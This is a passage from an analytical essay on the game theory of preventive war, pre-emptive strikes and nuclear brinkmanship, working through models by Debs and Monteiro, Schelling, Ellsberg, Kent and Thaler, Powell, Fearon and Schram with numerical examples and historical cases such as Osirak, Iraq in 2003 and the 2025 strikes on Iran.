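The running example simplifies this by leaving out bargaining over terms. If the trailing side builds nothing and the peace holds, it gets 0.2 and the leading side gets 0.8. If the leading side attacks, the trailing side gets 0.1 and the leading side gets 0.7. If the trailing side finishes the weapon, which is again certain to work, it gets 0.9 and the leading side gets 0.1. Building the weapon lowers the trailing side's payoff by 0.1.

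Suppose first that the leading side sees everything. An attack would leave it 0.1 worse off than peace, and a finished weapon would leave it 0.7 worse off, so it would certainly attack a project. The trailing side would then get 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 if it built and 0.2 if it didn't, so it doesn't build, and there is no war. Debs and Monteiro also find that the threat of preventive war is enough to keep the peace when the decision to invest is perfectly transparent.

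The threat of a preventive attack works only if the leading side would lose less from the attack than from the shift in power. If it would lose 0.05 from the new weapon but 0.1 from a war, it has no reason to attack, and the trailing side can build the weapon if it wants to.

Now suppose visibility is 0.5, so the leading side detects a project half the time. If it attacked only when it detected one, the trailing side's average payoff from building would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.4, and the trailing side would always build. Knowing that, the leading side should attack even when it detects nothing. But if it always attacked, the trailing side would have no reason to build, which would remove the leading side's reason to attack.

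The only stable outcome is for both sides to be unpredictable. The trailing side builds a quarter of the time. The leading side attacks whenever it finds a project, and two-thirds of the time when it finds none. When it finds none, the chance that a project exists is one in seven, which makes attacking and waiting equally good. So six out of seven attacks without evidence hit a side that has no project. Overall, war breaks out about 71% of the time.

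In these terms, there are two conditions for war. Prevention has to cost the leading side less than the finished weapon would, and visibility has to be low enough to tempt the trailing side:

(1 − visibility) × gain from the weapon > cost of building + visibility × loss from being attacked.

With a gain of 0.7 and the other two figures at 0.1, this holds when visibility is below 75%. Above 75%, the trailing side doesn't build and the leading side doesn't attack.

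The less a preventive attack hurts the attacker, the more likely an attack made without evidence is to hit a side that has built nothing. If attacking meant a loss of 0.3 for the leading side, it would need to see a three-in-seven chance that the other side was building the capability before it attacked, and four out of seven attacks without evidence would hit a side that had built nothing. With a loss of 0.1, six out of seven would. Debs and Monteiro likewise conclude that more effective preventive wars are more likely to fall on states that are not arming.

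The leading side is also much quicker to attack here than in the two-period example. There it could tolerate a 57% chance that the weapon would work, because the trailing side compensated it for waiting. A government can hardly offer its rival such compensation while denying that it has a project.

Transparency doesn't guarantee peace in every model. In Jackson and Morelli's (2007) *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, two countries choose their arms simultaneously, see each other's choice, and then decide whether to fight. They find that some risk of war remains unless the costs of war are very high or very low. If a certain level of arms guaranteed peace, one country could cut its own slightly, save money and still not be worth attacking, so that level wouldn't last. Arms in this model take effect at once, whereas Debs and Monteiro give the stronger side time to act after it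 sees an investment and before the investment takes effect. A late-stage capability also allows that time if the leading side sees it early enough.

### Iraq in 2003

In *What Caused the Iraq War*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) use their theory to explain the American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003, offering an alternative to widely shared views of the war. The invaders found no active nuclear weapons programme. According to Debs and Monteiro, the American government believed that an Iraqi bomb would greatly change the balance of power and that a war to prevent it would bring fairly small losses, and it could not rule out a hidden programme. The lack of conclusive evidence did little to reassure it, because a well-hidden programme would also have left little evidence.

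The theory explains how a government could knowingly attack on weak evidence without being irrational. It is less able to explain the beliefs behind the decision. The war led to years of occupation and insurgency and cost far more than its planners had expected. If they should have foreseen this, the decision rested on a bad estimate of the cost of prevention, which the model takes as given, as well as on uncertainty about Iraq. The government's motives are also in dispute. Levy notes in *Preventive War* that American leaders used popular fears of an Iraqi nuclear capability as a main rationale for war in 1991 and especially in 2003, but a public rationale is weak evidence of their private motives.

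### How long to wait

A leading side that has found a project still has to decide when to attack it. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that is developing nuclear weapons and a rival that can only imperfectly observe its progress, which depends partly on chance. If the two have no deal, the rival watches the programme and attacks when completion seems imminent.

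If the leading side waits, the project may stall and never need attacking. Suppose a young project has a 2% chance of finishing in the coming year and a 30% chance of stalling for good. The leading side loses 0.7 if the project finishes first and 0.1 if it has to attack. If it waits a year and then attacks a project that is still going, its expected loss is 0.02 × 0.7 + 0.68 × 0.1 = 0.082, less than the 0.1 it would lose by attacking now. For an older project, with a 10% chance of finishing and a 10% chance of stalling, the expected loss from waiting is 0.15, so the leading side should attack at once.

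The rival has to decide whether to attack without knowing how close the project is to completion. It may mistake an advanced project for a young one and be surprised by the weapon, or mistake a stalled project for a nearly finished one and fight an unnecessary war. Both outcomes occur in Bas and Coe's model, as do crises in which the rival suspects progress but can't confirm it.

Bas and Coe prove that in their model, once the weapon exists, the rival offers terms good enough for the new nuclear state to accept, so there is no war. The model assumes two rational states that know each other's strength. It leaves out the fear of an imminent strike, which can itself create danger after the weapon is ready.

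Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* draws on Bas and Coe's work to warn that better intelligence and strike forces, though meant to prevent states from seeking nuclear weapons, can encourage some to do so. The simplified game shows one way this could happen. If visibility rises from 50% to 70%, the leading side has more reason to trust a search that finds nothing, and it attacks without evidence 29% of the time instead of 67%. Building is then safer for a trailing side that escapes notice, so the trailing side builds 36% of the time instead of 25%. The overall chance of war still falls, from 71% to 46%. Above 75% visibility, the trailing side stops building altogether.

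Waiting also has a running cost. Powell describes a state that must maintain expensive forces indefinitely to deter its rival, and that may come to prefer a war that would remove the need. He cites President Eisenhower, who wrote to his secretary of state in 1953 about the burden of being ready at any moment to do more damage to the Soviet Union than it could do to the United States. In the running example, if constant readiness cost the leading side 0.03 a year, four years of it would cost more than an attack. This gives the leading side a motive for war, but not necessarily a decisive one, and Eisenhower did not attack.

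### Why inspection is hard to agree on

If war is likely because building is hidden, the trailing side could make it less likely by letting inspectors in. It has a strong interest in doing so, since in the simplified game a side that has built nothing is still attacked more often than not. But Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom reach such agreements, because the information that would reassure a rival can also help it attack.

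An agreement needs enough inspection to catch cheating. But inspectors who can look anywhere for a hidden workshop will also learn where the air defences and command posts are. Suppose what they learn would raise the leading side's chance of winning a war from 0.8 to 0.9. The trailing side's value for fighting then falls from 0.1 to zero, and it can expect worse terms in every later dispute. If the trailing side limits inspection to protect itself, the leading side can't tell whether it is being cautious or cheating. Sometimes any access that would satisfy the leading side is unsafe for the trailing side.

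Iraq in the 1990s is one of Coe and Vaynman's cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. Iraq obstructed them, partly because some of the sites they wanted to see mattered to Saddam Hussein's personal security. He had reason to worry, since American intelligence did use the inspections to gather its own information. The obstruction helped convince the United States that Iraq still had weapons to hide.

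The dilemma is milder when inspectors can check one thing without learning much else. For example, they can count missiles at a known base, or seal a store of nuclear fuel and return later to check that the seal is intact. A secret project at an unknown site is close to the worst case. The leading side could promise not to use what the inspectors find, but that wouldn't help much, because it would have the most reason to break the promise when the trailing side most needed it to hold.

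Timing is a further obstacle. In a later paper, *Give Peace a (Second) Chance* (2018), Bas and Coe find that a state is most likely to give up its nuclear programme in return for concessions when the programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, and unlikely to do so in between. Sanctions are enough to enforce an early deal, but a late one needs the threat of immediate war and has to be more generous because the state is giving up more. A state that expects the better offer later will refuse the early one and keep building. Waiting is risky for the trailing side, because its rival is readiest to attack at the same stage that it can expect the best offer.

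Accepting inspection has not always protected a nuclear programme. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* examines a record that includes more than ten military strikes. Many of the programmes that came under threat were officially peaceful and under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog.

### What the strikes achieved

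In most of the models, a preventive attack starts a war that settles the contest. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, object that most real wars do not. By their count, 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended without total military victory for one side. If the commitment problem caused a war and both sides survive it, something in the fighting must have removed the problem, and the standard theory doesn't explain how. For a late capability, one possible answer is that the attacker can destroy the project itself and leave the rest of the country alone. But a country whose factory is bombed still knows how to build another and may still have its reasons for wanting one.

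The best-known test of attacking early is Israel's air raid of 7 June 1981, which destroyed Iraq's French-supplied Osirak reactor before it had begun operating. The raid ended any chance of using that reactor to make plutonium for a bomb, but it is much less clear whether it delayed an Iraqi bomb. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who drew on Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the reactor had been poorly suited to weapons work and that Iraq had no firm weapons programme in 1981. Saddam Hussein ordered one after the raid. Iraq switched to enriching uranium, hid the work from inspectors, and had made considerable progress by the 1991 Gulf War.

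Defenders of the raid can reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and that Saddam might have found a way to exploit the reactor if he had kept it. There is no way to test whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. But if it did, the delay depended heavily on the later war over Kuwait, which Israel could not have foreseen in 1981. After that war, inspectors uncovered and dismantled Iraq's secret programme.

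Iran's programme was much larger and more dispersed. Israel began bombing it on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Estimates of how long this delayed the programme varied widely. An early American intelligence assessment, which leaked within days, put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon's spokesman said at the start of July that it was one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought that Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. These estimates partly measure different things, since running a few centrifuges is much easier than rebuilding the industrial programme Iran had before, and enriched uranium must still be made into a weapon.

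The uranium Iran already had may matter more than the buildings. The IAEA estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms enriched to 60% when the attacks began, enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July 2025. Some inspectors later returned to the country but did not regain access to the bombed enrichment sites. In November the IAEA reported that it had been unable to verify the stockpile for months. Satellite images that autumn also showed construction continuing at a deeply buried site near Natanz whose purpose Iran had not explained.

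In both countries the attacker hit the sites it knew about, and outsiders afterwards knew less about what remained. In the simplified game, the threat of attack deters the trailing side when visibility is 80%, but if visibility falls to 50%, building in secret becomes worth the risk. A strike that delays the program by two years may therefore still not be worthwhile if the attacker then has to guess whether there is anything left to hit.

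## Fear of being struck first

As a late capability nears use, either side may strike first because it fears the other is about to. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, used the example of a homeowner facing an armed burglar to ask whether such fear reinforces itself. The homeowner may shoot because he thinks the burglar will, or because he thinks the burglar expects him to, and so on. Each further step in this reasoning might add to the danger until a small initial risk leads to a shooting.

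### When fear multiplies

In the version printed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), Schelling gives both sides the same payoffs: 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, 0 for a simultaneous attack, and −0.5 for being the victim of a surprise attack. He then assumes that each side has a fixed chance of attacking when it shouldn't, perhaps because of a mistake or an irrational leader, and that both sides know these chances.

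If the chance is 20% on each side, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so both wait. If one side's chance is 80%, its rival does better by attacking. The erratic side expects this, so it attacks too. Mutual fear adds nothing to the original risk while both chances are below 50%, but war is certain once either is above that.

Mutual fear doesn't gradually lead calculating players into war. If a 20% risk of being struck first isn't reason enough to attack, both sides can see that, so neither has to worry that the other will attack out of fear.

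When the players are nervous, fear raises the chance that one of them shoots, whether or not anyone has decided to. The homeowner's hand shakes, the burglar sees it and grows more frightened, and the homeowner notices the burglar's fear, so the risk can grow with each round.

Schelling found that calculating governments can end up in the same spiral if they rely on imperfect warning systems. A warning system can miss a real attack or report one that isn't happening, and for a given budget, making one error less likely makes the other more likely. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will act on weaker evidence. That makes it more likely to fire on a false alarm, which gives its rival a reason to act on weaker evidence too.

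How much control leaders have therefore matters as well as what they stand to gain. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) classifies crises by how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and how controllable escalation is.

### The critical risk

How afraid does a side have to be before it attacks? Let P be the value of peace, F the value of striking first, S the value of suffering a first strike, and B the value when both strike. If a side puts the chance of an attack by its rival at r, waiting is worth (1 − r)P + rS and striking is worth (1 − r)F + rB. Striking is better when

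r > (P − F) / [(P − F) + (B − S)].

P − F is what a side loses by attacking a rival that would have waited. B − S is what it gains by attacking, rather than waiting, when the rival does attack. With P = 1, F = 0.8, S = −1 and B = −0.5, these differences are 0.2 and 0.5, so the threshold is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%. The four payoffs measure how good or bad each outcome is for a side, not its share of the prize.

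*The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) called this threshold the critical risk. The four-payoff formula matches one that Schelling gives in a footnote. Ellsberg's version is simpler because it gives striking the same value whatever the rival does. The threshold is then (P − F) / (P − S), which is 10% with the same numbers. The 10% and 29% figures differ only because of the value assigned to both sides striking at once, which no government is likely to know. The critical risk is therefore more useful for comparing two situations than for predicting an attack.

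Ellsberg used it to test military proposals, such as putting American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. These missiles would add a good deal to an American first strike but little to American retaliation, because Soviet forces could destroy them before they were launched. The Soviet Union would then have more to fear from waiting and the United States more to gain from attacking, so both critical risks would fall. Missiles on submarines have the opposite effect. If enough of a force is certain to survive, the rival gains nothing by striking first even when it is sure that an attack is coming, so its critical risk is 100%.

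A low critical risk makes false alarms dangerous. Suppose a government thinks there is a 1% chance of an attack during a crisis. Its warning system detects 95% of real attacks and has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm. If the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 32%.

That is just enough to justify striking if the critical risk is 29%. But the rival may have a similar system and the same threshold, so it too has a 2% chance of attacking on a false alarm. This brings the chance of an attack before any alarm to about 3%, and an alarm raises it to 59%. This is a numerical example of Schelling's spiral. If both sides' critical risk were 67%, neither would strike on one alarm, so neither would have to allow for the other doing so.

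Ellsberg also noted that a government becomes harder to deter when its prospects without a nuclear war get worse, for example because it is losing a limited war. P represents those prospects in the formula, and if it falls from 1 to 0.85, the critical risk drops from 29% to 9%. At 0.8, peace is worth no more than striking first, so the slightest fear of being struck first is enough to favor a strike. A side that is falling behind can therefore become dangerous even if neither side's weapons change.

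### What Kent and Thaler measured

In RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989), Glenn Kent, a retired US Air Force general, and David Thaler presented an index of first-strike stability that leaves out P. In his 2008 RAND memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent objected that analysts usually compared what Soviet leaders would lose by striking first with what they would lose by doing nothing, which the analysts assumed was zero. Kent thought that in a crisis, leaders on either side might instead compare striking first with striking second.

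He and Thaler defined the cost of a nuclear war to one side as

cost = damage to itself + 0.3 × (1 − damage to its rival),

where damage is the fraction destroyed of what a side values, such as its people, industry and leadership. The weight of 0.3 reflects a judgement that each side cares more about limiting its own losses than about inflicting them. The index divides each side's cost of going first by its cost of going second, and multiplies the two ratios. At 1, going first gains neither side anything. At 0, one side could escape all cost by going first.

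Suppose each side would lose 60% of what it values if it struck first and 80% if it struck second. A side's combined loss is its own loss plus 0.3 times the share of the opponent's value that survives. This is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.66 for striking first and 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.92 for striking second. The ratio of the first to the second is about 0.72 for each side, and multiplying the two sides' ratios gives an index of 0.51. If both sides moved more weapons to where they could survive an attack, so that striking first still meant losing 75%, the index would rise to 0.86.

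To estimate the damage, Kent and Thaler worked out how an attacker would use its weapons. It would first strike the targets where each weapon could destroy the most enemy weapons, such as submarines in port and bombers on the ground, then missiles in hardened silos. Each side could use its remaining weapons against what the other valued.

They concluded that Soviet and American forces were fairly stable. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) had already found in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* that cutting the number of weapons alone would do little for stability and might harm it, because how the two sides base their forces matters more. Glasser was less reassuring. In *Nuclear pre-emption and crisis stability, 1985-1990*, he distinguished several kinds of incentive to strike first and calculated an increase in crisis instability over those five years.

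Kent and Thaler found that a missile defence too weak to stop a full attack may still stop retaliation by the weapons that survive a first strike. In one of Kent's illustrations, each superpower can shoot down 3,800 missile warheads. The United States starts with 5,000, enough to overwhelm the Soviet defence. After a Soviet first strike it has 3,800 left, all of which the defence can shoot down, so the Soviet Union is safe from American missiles only if it strikes first.

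Kent and Thaler (1990) found in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* that nationwide defences would generally erode stability, though a defence thin enough to stop only accidental launches or small attacks by other countries might not. Kent once showed an official of the American missile defence programme a chart on which middling levels of defence formed a "sinkhole" of instability. The official pointed near its centre and said, "This is where we want to be." A late capability could be a defence of this kind, which would create an incentive to strike first even though it couldn't attack anything.

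Kent acknowledged some of the index's omissions, namely stress, bad information and misread intentions, which he considered causes of crisis instability but couldn't quantify. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, gave these more weight. He was concerned about leaders who come to believe that war is inevitable and that they must strike while they can, more out of desperation and fatalism than calculation.

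When one side is losing the contest, the index's larger omission is that it compares two ways a nuclear war could start but compares neither with avoiding one. It therefore stays the same while the trailing side's position collapses. The index also combines both sides into a single figure, so ratios of 0.5 and 1 produce the same result as two ratios of 0.71, although only one side is tempted to strike in the first case and both are in the second.

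### The option to back down

The critical-risk formula includes only two choices for a side that fears attack, striking or waiting, but that side could also back down. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, showed that a crisis can be completely stable even when striking first carries an advantage, and identified four general conditions that ensure this. A first-strike advantage alone need not lead to an attack if a side that fears being attacked can still end the crisis by backing down.

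Suppose the side in the example can also concede, and that conceding is worth 0.5 and removes the danger. The side then waits as long as it puts the chance of an attack below 25%. Above that it concedes, because striking is worth less than 0.5 by then. It never strikes, however much it fears an attack. A rival that knows this has no reason to fear a strike or pre-empt one.

The argument depends on how bad conceding is. If conceding is worth 0, the side strikes when it thinks the chance of being attacked is between 29% and 62%, and concedes only above 62%. If conceding is worth −0.5, as bad as a war in which both strike, it is never better than striking, so the original formula applies and the side strikes at anything above 29%.

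A side facing certain defeat may be in that last position, since the concession its rival wants may be the defeat itself. This is more likely if defeat would end the state, or bring prison or death to the leaders making the decision. Many defeats are much milder. A government about to lose a border province can usually accept the loss, and Powell's argument still applies.

Conceding also has to remove the danger. The commitment problem can prevent that, because a trailing side that gives up its late capability can't easily resist further demands. Governments also need time to agree on terms, which may take days, and a warning of incoming missiles may leave them only minutes.

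### Unfinished and exposed

While the capability is unfinished, the leading side has no need to fear its use. The main danger is still a preventive attack by the leading side. The trailing side may well fear one, but it could strike first only with its weaker existing forces.

This changes if the leading side can't tell whether the capability is finished. Suppose it sees a 40% chance that the weapon is ready and a 50% chance that a finished weapon would be used. Its estimate of an attack is then 20%, below the critical risk of 29%. If new intelligence raises the chance that the weapon is ready to 70%, the estimate rises to 35% and the leading side strikes, even though the project may well still be a year from completion. Secrecy can therefore expose an unfinished project to a pre-emptive attack, even while protecting it from a preventive one.

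### Finished but vulnerable

When the capability works but an attack could still destroy it, both sides have a strong reason to strike first. If the trailing side waits, it may lose the weapon and everything it spent on it, and return to a contest it was already losing. Strategists call this use-it-or-lose-it pressure. The leading side, if it waits, may suffer a decisive blow that it could have prevented. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, in a passage quoted by the Hudson Institute, warned that a side's vulnerability both tempts and compels its rival to strike.

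Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of lecture notes, gives an example from 1941, when the United States relied on B-17 bombers to deter Japan. The bombers were vulnerable to attack, and by this account their vulnerability encouraged Japan to strike. This simplifies the history, because Japan had wider reasons for going to war.

Fear of losing the weapon to a first strike may also lead the trailing side to keep it ready to fire, let local commanders use it if they lose contact with the capital, or act on a single warning. Each of these measures makes the weapon harder to destroy before it can be used, but also more likely to be used by mistake.

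All this assumes that the trailing side still prefers peace (P) to striking first (F). If the capability would win outright with little loss to the trailing side, F is greater than P, and that side has a reason to use it even if it doesn't fear being struck first. F can stay below P if the leading side could inflict terrible damage in retaliation even in defeat, or if it would concede so much once the capability exists that using it would gain little more.

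### Finished and protected

Suppose the trailing side now moves the capability into deep tunnels or onto submarines, where an attack can't destroy it. The table shows how this could change the critical risks. The payoffs are invented, and the changes in them matter more than their exact size.

| | P | F | S | B | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either side, capability vulnerable | 1 | 0.8 | −1 | −0.5 | 29% |
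| Trailing side, capability protected | 1 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 67% |
| Leading side, capability protected | 1 | −0.6 | −1 | −0.8 | 89% |

The trailing side can absorb an attack and still use the weapon, so being struck first does it less harm. It can therefore wait for better evidence, even though striking first is as attractive to it as before. The leading side gains much less from striking first, because the weapon would survive to be used in retaliation.

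The leading side has also lost its chance to stop the capability by force, and must bargain or deter its rival from using it. Leading sides tend to care more about this loss than about the reduced danger. Kent recalled in his RAND memoir that around 1985 an American government working group criticised an arms control proposal of his because it "allowed, and even encouraged" the Soviet Union to make its forces less vulnerable. Kent considered this the proposal's merit, and the group removed the sentence containing the criticism only after he protested vigorously.

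Schelling had similarly concluded that a rich country might gain by paying for its rival's warning system. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners whose shared vault has a separate padlock for each. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business.

Moving a weapon from its known base to a protected site is dangerous, because the move looks much like preparing to fire and shows the leading side that its chance to attack is about to disappear. Kent thought that governments should learn to regard such moves as stabilising if they came early in a crisis. He preferred forces that were protected every day, because then nobody has to decide under pressure whether to move them. A trailing side could follow this advice by building the tunnels before the weapon, so that the weapon is never both finished and exposed. However,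 the leading side would then have to attack earlier if it meant to attack, which adds to the danger of a preventive war.

Protection also can't help a trailing side that has too little to lose. If its position worsens until P is 0.85, protecting the capability raises its critical risk from 9% to 33%, but at 0.8 or below, the critical risk is zero with or without protection. The leading side may then be nearly certain of an attack, and if it puts the probability above 89%, it should strike first even though the weapon will survive. Better peace terms would do more than protection in that case. With the capability protected, terms that raised P from 0.8 to 0.9 would raise the trailing side's critical risk from zero to 50%.

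## Weapons held for the moment of defeat

Some weapons are useful to a losing side even though they can't help it win. A late capability would turn defeat into victory, whereas a small nuclear arsenal aimed at the enemy's cities might leave the result on the battlefield unchanged but do so much damage that the enemy's victory wouldn't be worth having. A last-resort threat is a threat to use such a weapon only when facing defeat or destruction.

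Suppose again that each side holds half the province. Fighting to the end is worth 0.7 to the leading side, more than the 0.5 it already has. Now give the trailing side a weapon that would do the leading side damage worth 3, or three times the value of the whole prize. If the leading side sees a probability u that its defeated rival would use the weapon, fighting to the end is worth

0.8 × (1 − 3u) − 0.1 = 0.7 − 2.4u.

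This falls below 0.5 once u is above about 8%, so the leading side should keep the peace even if it thinks the threat is very probably a bluff. The trailing side still has only a 20% chance of winning a war, and fighting is worth at most 0.1 to it. The weapon therefore protects the trailing side's half of the province but doesn't help it conquer the other half.

A state might reverse a battle by dropping a bomb on the invading army. If it drops the same bomb on the invader's capital after losing the battle, it can only punish the invader.

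### Why carry out the threat?

Once the trailing side has lost, its threat has failed, and carrying it out won't undo the defeat. If the victor would retaliate, using the weapon makes things worse. A government that cares only about what happens next should surrender. If the leading side is sure its rival will reason this way, u is zero and fighting is worth 0.7 again.

Real governments may be less predictable. Leaders who expect the victor to kill them personally have little to lose by retaliating, and some people want revenge even when it gains them nothing. Since a chance of 8% is enough in the example, such doubts alone might deter an attack. But a government that relies on them is betting its survival on its rival's guess about its state of mind, so strategists have looked for a more reliable deterrent.

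One answer is to automate the decision to retaliate. In a 1960 text reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), Kahn imagined a device, costing perhaps $10 billion, that could destroy all human life. It would sit deep underground, connected to a computer and hundreds of sensors, and would go off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. Nobody could stop it, so an attacker would have no reason to hope that the United States would decide not to retaliate.

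Kahn then extended the idea to lesser offences. The United States would publish a list of forbidden Soviet acts, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected one. He expected the Soviet Union to rush to build its own machine with its own list. The first rule on each list would probably forbid the other side from building a doomsday machine, so the two could not safely coexist.

Kahn thought the machine was a bad idea even though it made deterrence as likely as possible to work, because a failure would kill too many people too automatically. If such a machine had a 1% chance each year of going off by mistake, the chance over twenty years would be 18%. He also thought that neither superpower would want one because each was fairly content with its position. This argument is less reassuring when a government is about to lose a war, because it is not content with its position. But he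 believed that most leaders, if they had to choose, would rather surrender than buy the machine.

The Soviet Union built a somewhat similar system, Perimeter, and put it into service in the 1980s. It could send launch orders to Soviet missiles if an attack had killed the leadership, which made a decapitating strike less attractive. By most accounts, officers in a protected bunker still had to approve the launch, so the decision was not left to a computer.

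### Leaving something to chance

Schelling's answer was to threaten a risk of nuclear war. A government may be unable to convince anyone that it would deliberately start one, but it can take steps that make one more likely to start by accident, panic or misunderstanding. He called this a threat that leaves something to chance. His example is two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe it, but if the first starts rocking the boat, they are both in danger whatever he intends.

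Schelling recommended the tactic particularly to a side in danger of losing a limited war. Such a side may do better to keep a moderate risk of a larger war, for example by bringing in new weapons or widening the area of fighting. Announcing that the risk has risen from 2% to 7% would achieve nothing, because the enemy has to see something that makes the war harder to control.

The size of the risk matters more when a side wants to make its enemy stop an attack than when it wants to deter one. A deterrent threat creates no risk if the enemy obeys, but a trailing side whose enemy is already advancing has to run the risk until the enemy complies. Schelling imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and may set off a general war. If the daily chance of war is 1% and the enemy needs ten days to halt its army, the chance of war within those ten days is about 10%. If the daily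 chance is 10%, the total rises to about 65%, and a war that destroys both sides will probably start before the enemy can comply.

*The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) includes both accidents and failures of self-control among the sources of the risk of nuclear escalation. A leader who would surrender if calm may not be calm when defeat is near. This makes the leader's threat more believable, but even the leader can't be sure how large the risk is.

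### From a wrestling match to an auction

If both sides can add to a shared risk, the side with the weaker army won't necessarily be the one to give way. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, where size, strength and skill decide the outcome. He argues that an intense conflict between states with secure nuclear forces is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war or by doing limited nuclear damage. A side that has lost on the conventional battlefield still has its nuclear forces, so it can still raise the bid.

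What a side will bid depends on how much it cares. Suppose a nuclear war would leave either side 9 worse off than giving in. If prevailing is worth v more than giving in, a side will accept a risk of up to

v / (v + 9).

A last-resort threat is most useful when its owner would lose the most by giving in. The leading side would gain 1 by prevailing, so it will accept a risk of up to 10%. If giving in would end the trailing side's existence as a state, and avoiding that is worth 3 to it, it will accept up to 25% and win the auction. If the dispute is over a border post worth only 0.5 to the trailing side, it will accept about 5% and should give way.

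Fearon's example is North Korea, whose population is about 7% the size of the United States'. Before nuclear weapons, he argues, such a state would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it was allied with another great power. Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about keeping power than his enemies care about removing him, and his weapons let him act on that difference. The argument requires the weapons to survive a first strike, and Fearon doubts that even advanced AI could make a disarming strike reliable.

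Unlike an ordinary auction, where only the winner pays, this one exposes both sides to the risk, and neither knows the other's limit. If each expects the other to stop at a 10% risk while both are willing to go to 20%, they may keep bidding until they end up in a war that neither wanted.

### How much force the leading side dares to use

The auction also affects how the leading side fights. A larger force is more likely to win, but it is also more likely to cause a nuclear war, perhaps by threatening the enemy's missiles or frightening its commanders. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell, 2015) models this trade-off, which earlier accounts of brinkmanship had largely left out.

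In the model, a challenger chooses how much force to bring, which sets its chance of winning a conventional war. The defender can then raise the risk of escalation. The table below leaves out the defender's move for now. It assumes winning is worth 1 to the leading side, a nuclear war −9, and staying at home or losing a conventional war 0.

| Force used | Chance of winning if the war stays conventional | Risk of nuclear war | Value to the leading side | Value if the risk doubles |
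|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border operation | 40% | 1% | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Large offensive | 70% | 3% | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Full invasion | 90% | 10% | −0.09 | −1.08 |

The leading side chooses the large offensive. It would win more often with a full invasion, but the added risk outweighs the better odds. If every risk doubles, it chooses the border operation, and if every risk is five times as high, it does not attack.

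Now suppose the trailing side can add risk, for example by moving its nuclear weapons out of storage. The leading side would call off the large offensive if the risk rose above about 7%, and the border operation if it rose above about 4%. Suppose also that a large offensive would create enough confusion for the trailing side to raise the risk to 10%, while a border operation would let it raise the risk to only 3%. The leading side then does better with the border operation, because the trailing side can't raise the risk enough to make it call that operation off.

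In a 2012 lecture on an earlier version of the model, *Nuclear Brinkmanship and Military Power*, Powell explained that if both sides know which of them will accept more risk, there is no contest of nerves. In that model, a challenger that knows the defender is more resolute limits its force so that the defender can't outbid it in risk. Uncertainty about resolve causes dangerous crises because it can lead a challenger to bring a great deal of force and both sides to run a high risk. The 2015 paper adds that the more likely the defender is to be the more resolute side, the less force the challenger brings. A trailing side that would fight to the last to survive therefore gains from making this obvious, but a side that wouldn't has reason to pretend that it would.

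Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, disputes the link between force and risk. In his model, the danger comes mostly from time. Each extra week of fighting brings more chances for a false alarm or a strike on the wrong target, and evenly matched armies fight for longer. The chance that a war turns nuclear is

n / [n + α / (p(1 − p))],

where p is one side's chance of winning the conventional war, n is the rate at which accidents and misjudgements cause nuclear war, and α sets how fast wars end by ordinary means. With values he uses for one illustration (n = 0.04 and α = 0.1), the chance is 9% for an even war, 6% when one side has an 80% chance of winning, and 3.5% when it has a 90% chance.

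By this reasoning, a strong side may reduce the nuclear risk by attacking with overwhelming force and finishing quickly. Schram thinks this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 so decisively. A quick defeat hurts a trailing side that relies on chance, because it has less time to get lucky. In the appendix to his paper, Schram also questions Powell's assumption that a defender can raise the nuclear risk in full view of its rival without changing the conventional odds. A defender could falsely claim to have put its forces on a hair trigger, whereas troops are easier to see.

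However, Schram's model covers disputes over things that neither side would deliberately start a nuclear war to keep. In a war for survival, a quick advance may make the losing government decide sooner whether to use nuclear weapons, so Powell's assumption that more force means more risk seems safer.

### A few weapons to stop a war

A losing government could also use a few nuclear weapons in the hope of shocking its enemy into halting. In Schelling's view, such a strike harms the victim through both the damage itself and the higher risk that the war escalates out of control. Limited use might still achieve something, unlike revenge after defeat, so a threat of it is easier to believe. If it fails, though, the losing side may suffer a nuclear defeat instead of a conventional one.

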